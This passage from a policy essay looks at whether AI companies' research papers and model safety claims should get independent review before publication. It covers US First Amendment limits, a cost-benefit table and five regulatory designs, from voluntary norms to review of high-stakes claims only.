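This objection is convincing for a proof that nobody's safety depends on, but not when readers can't see the evidence. Volunteers could not have found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, because the company had not published the individual answers. Volunteers also choose what to read, so an error in a dull paper may go unnoticed for years.

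### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' freedom of speech as well as individuals', as the Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of penalizing them afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that the state had used to shut down a newspaper. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), it wrote that any system of prior restraints faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

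Even national security doesn't easily overcome that presumption. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court refused, six to three, to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper had printed similar information.

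*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is closer to AI research. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

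These cases suggest that courts would strike down a law that made AI companies get approval for every paper. A proof or a study of unemployment would probably get the fullest protection because it is not an advertisement. A review rule with a short deadline and no veto would have a better chance, but it would still delay publication by a month, and the government would have to justify that delay for each kind of paper.

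#### Claims that help sell a product

Advertising gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the government may ban misleading commercial claims. The Court also noted that the usual doctrine on prior restraint may not apply to commercial speech.

Courts might or might not treat a risk report as commercial speech. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Court treated a condom maker's informational pamphlets as commercial speech, although they discussed important public issues. It relied on the combination of three features. The pamphlets were advertisements, they mentioned particular products, and the company had a financial motive for sending them. A risk report has the last two features, but it does not look much like an advertisement, and it deals with open scientific questions. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a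 federal appeals court refused to let a drug company sue its competitors for false advertising over the conclusions of a scientific article about their products.

Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by regulating the sale of the model instead of the publication of the report, as the FDA does with drugs. Such a law would let a company publish any safety study but require outside review before the company could sell the model. Companies might answer that a model is software and that software is speech, as Bernstein argued, so this law would probably end up in court too.

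#### Compulsory labels

A law requiring companies to print "not externally reviewed" on their papers would compel speech without stopping anyone from publishing. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) lets the government require purely factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

A more recent case is less encouraging. California required certain unlicensed pregnancy centres to post a notice saying that the state had not licensed them as medical facilities. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this was probably unconstitutional, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice and the centres had to print it in as many as 13 languages, even in their advertisements. One short line on a company's safety claims would be far less burdensome,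 but lawmakers would still need evidence that readers had mistaken unreviewed work for reviewed work. The label would also be harder to defend on a mathematics paper than on a claim about a product.

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private organizations, so a journal, newspaper or charity can require any review. A federal agency can attach conditions to research it pays for, but under *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it can't use its money to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme.

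### When review is worth the cost

Prior review pays for itself when

(chance of a serious error) × (chance that review catches it) × (harm avoided) > cost of review + cost of delay.

Reviewing a paper before publication prevents only the harm that an error would cause before readers found it themselves. If volunteers would find the error within a week, review prevents at most a week's harm.

The table applies this test to two theorems and to a safety claim with two possible levels of harm. All the numbers are illustrative. An error in either theorem would lead 20 mathematicians to waste 40 hours each, at $100 an hour, before someone noticed it. Two readers would spend 40 hours each on the review, at $150 an hour. The safety claim is that a new model can't help an unskilled criminal break into hospital computers. Reviewing it would take 30 days, and each day's delay would cost the company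 and its customers $1 million.

| | Theorem with a Lean proof | Theorem without one | Safety claim, moderate harm | Safety claim, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that review catches it | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Harm avoided | $80,000 | $80,000 | $500 million | $10 billion |
| **Expected benefit** | $800 | $4,000 | $7.5 million | $150 million |
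| Cost of review | $12,000 | $12,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of delay | $5,000 | $5,000 | $30 million | $30 million |
| **Worth it?** | No | No | No | Yes |

On these numbers, a full review of the computer-checked theorem costs about 20 times what it saves. A narrower check might still be worthwhile. A specialist could compare a short Lean statement with the original problem in two hours, for $300. If that caught 40% of serious errors, the expected benefit would be $640. The specialist could do this while the company finishes the paper, so it wouldn't delay publication.

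The theorem without a Lean proof also fails the test, because a full review would pay for itself only if it avoided more than $340,000 in harm. That much harm is plausible for a famous problem that hundreds of people work on, but not for most of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

For the safety claim, the value of review depends almost entirely on how long it delays the release. If the harm would be moderate, review is worthwhile only if the delay is six days or less. Reviewers could meet that limit by starting work while the company is still developing the model, which is a good reason to give them access early. Even a month's delay is justified if the harm would be severe, at ten billion dollars. That is roughly the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread around the world.

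The test leaves out two benefits of review. Staff who expect an outsider to read their work may make fewer mistakes, and a favourable review gives readers more reason to trust a correct result. It also leaves out the false alarms that reviewers sometimes raise. The test's inputs are guesses, and a company eager to release a model will tend to guess low, so someone else should set them when a claim could affect millions of people.

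### Five ways to design a requirement

| Design | Who would enforce it? | How could a company evade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norm | Researchers, journalists and customers, by criticizing companies | Ignore it, or follow only the cheap parts |
| Condition set by journals or funders | Editors and grant-makers | Publish on its own website with its own money |
| "Not externally reviewed" label | A consumer protection agency, or preprint servers and newspapers | Get a quick review from a friendly expert |
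| Requirement for high-stakes claims only | A regulator, when the company releases a model | Make the claim vaguer, or call it exploratory |
| Legal mandate for everything | A government office and the courts | Stop publishing, or call the research marketing |

#### Voluntary norms

Hairer admits that AI companies can ignore AGMAI's advice and expects them to spin whatever the group says. In a comment on his essay, Jerome Buzzi wrote that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested.

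The events of September suggest that public pressure can still have some effect. According to Hairer, AGMAI grew out of OpenAI's response to the Fields Medallists' declaration. Less than four weeks after the declaration, OpenAI published its number of attempts and its computing estimates along with the October results. But it skipped some recommendations that would have taken little effort, such as publishing the prompts, and nobody could make it do more.

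#### Journals and funders

A journal could refuse any result that a company announced before outsiders had reviewed it. *The New England Journal of Medicine* set a precedent with the Ingelfinger rule, under which it turned away findings that had already appeared elsewhere. Researchers who want a career outside the company would then have a reason to press their managers to wait for review.

The companies need journals much less than professors do. They pay for their own research, and a blog post already gets them news coverage. Journals are also short of reviewers, and Scientific American reports that editors are receiving more AI-generated proofs than they can vet. A journal's refusal would matter most when a company needs something only a journal can provide, such as the refereed publication that the Clay Mathematics Institute normally expects before it considers awarding a million-dollar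 prize.

#### Labels

Labeling papers to show whether they have been independently reviewed would cost almost nothing and would not delay publication. medRxiv, a preprint server for medical research, already warns readers that its papers have not been peer reviewed. However, a simple "reviewed" or "not reviewed" label would be easy to game, since a company could pay a friendly professor to skim the paper.

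A more specific label would be harder to abuse. It might say, "Two specialists, named below, checked the proof. Nobody outside the company checked the citations." To mislead readers, the company would have to lie about a fact that the named specialists could contradict. Journalists could ask for this information before they cover a result, without waiting for a law.

#### A mandate for everything

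A law covering all company research is the weakest of the five designs. It would have to define research. If it covered only formal papers, companies would publish blog posts instead. If it covered blog posts, it would also have to deal with conference talks and employees' social media accounts. Reviewers would spend most of their time on papers that fail the cost test, companies would publish less bad news, and American courts would probably strike the law down.

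#### High-stakes claims only

A narrower law could require independent review only when a company releases a powerful new model and relies on a claim that the model is safe enough. The regulator would choose the reviewers, who would get access to the model before its release and have a fixed number of days to finish. They would publish their findings on the day of the release but could not block it. Warnings would be exempt, so an employee who found a new danger could publish a warning at once if the company agreed. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice already accept outside testing of some models, though with exceptions and less publicity.

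This design requires review where an error would do the most harm and where readers can't check the evidence themselves. It would also survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a mandate to review everything, because it regulates the release of a product. It would not stop a company from releasing a model despite a damning review. Giving the regulator power to block the release would prevent this, but would also mean longer delays and a bigger legal fight.

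Companies would try to avoid the rule by claiming less. Instead of saying that a model can't help criminals break into hospital networks, a company might say that it "found no evidence of significant additional risk", which is hard to prove wrong. The regulator could prevent this by writing the questions itself. It might ask how often people with no training in computer security broke into a test network with the model's help, and how often without it. The company would have to answer with numbers, which the reviewers could check by repeating the test.
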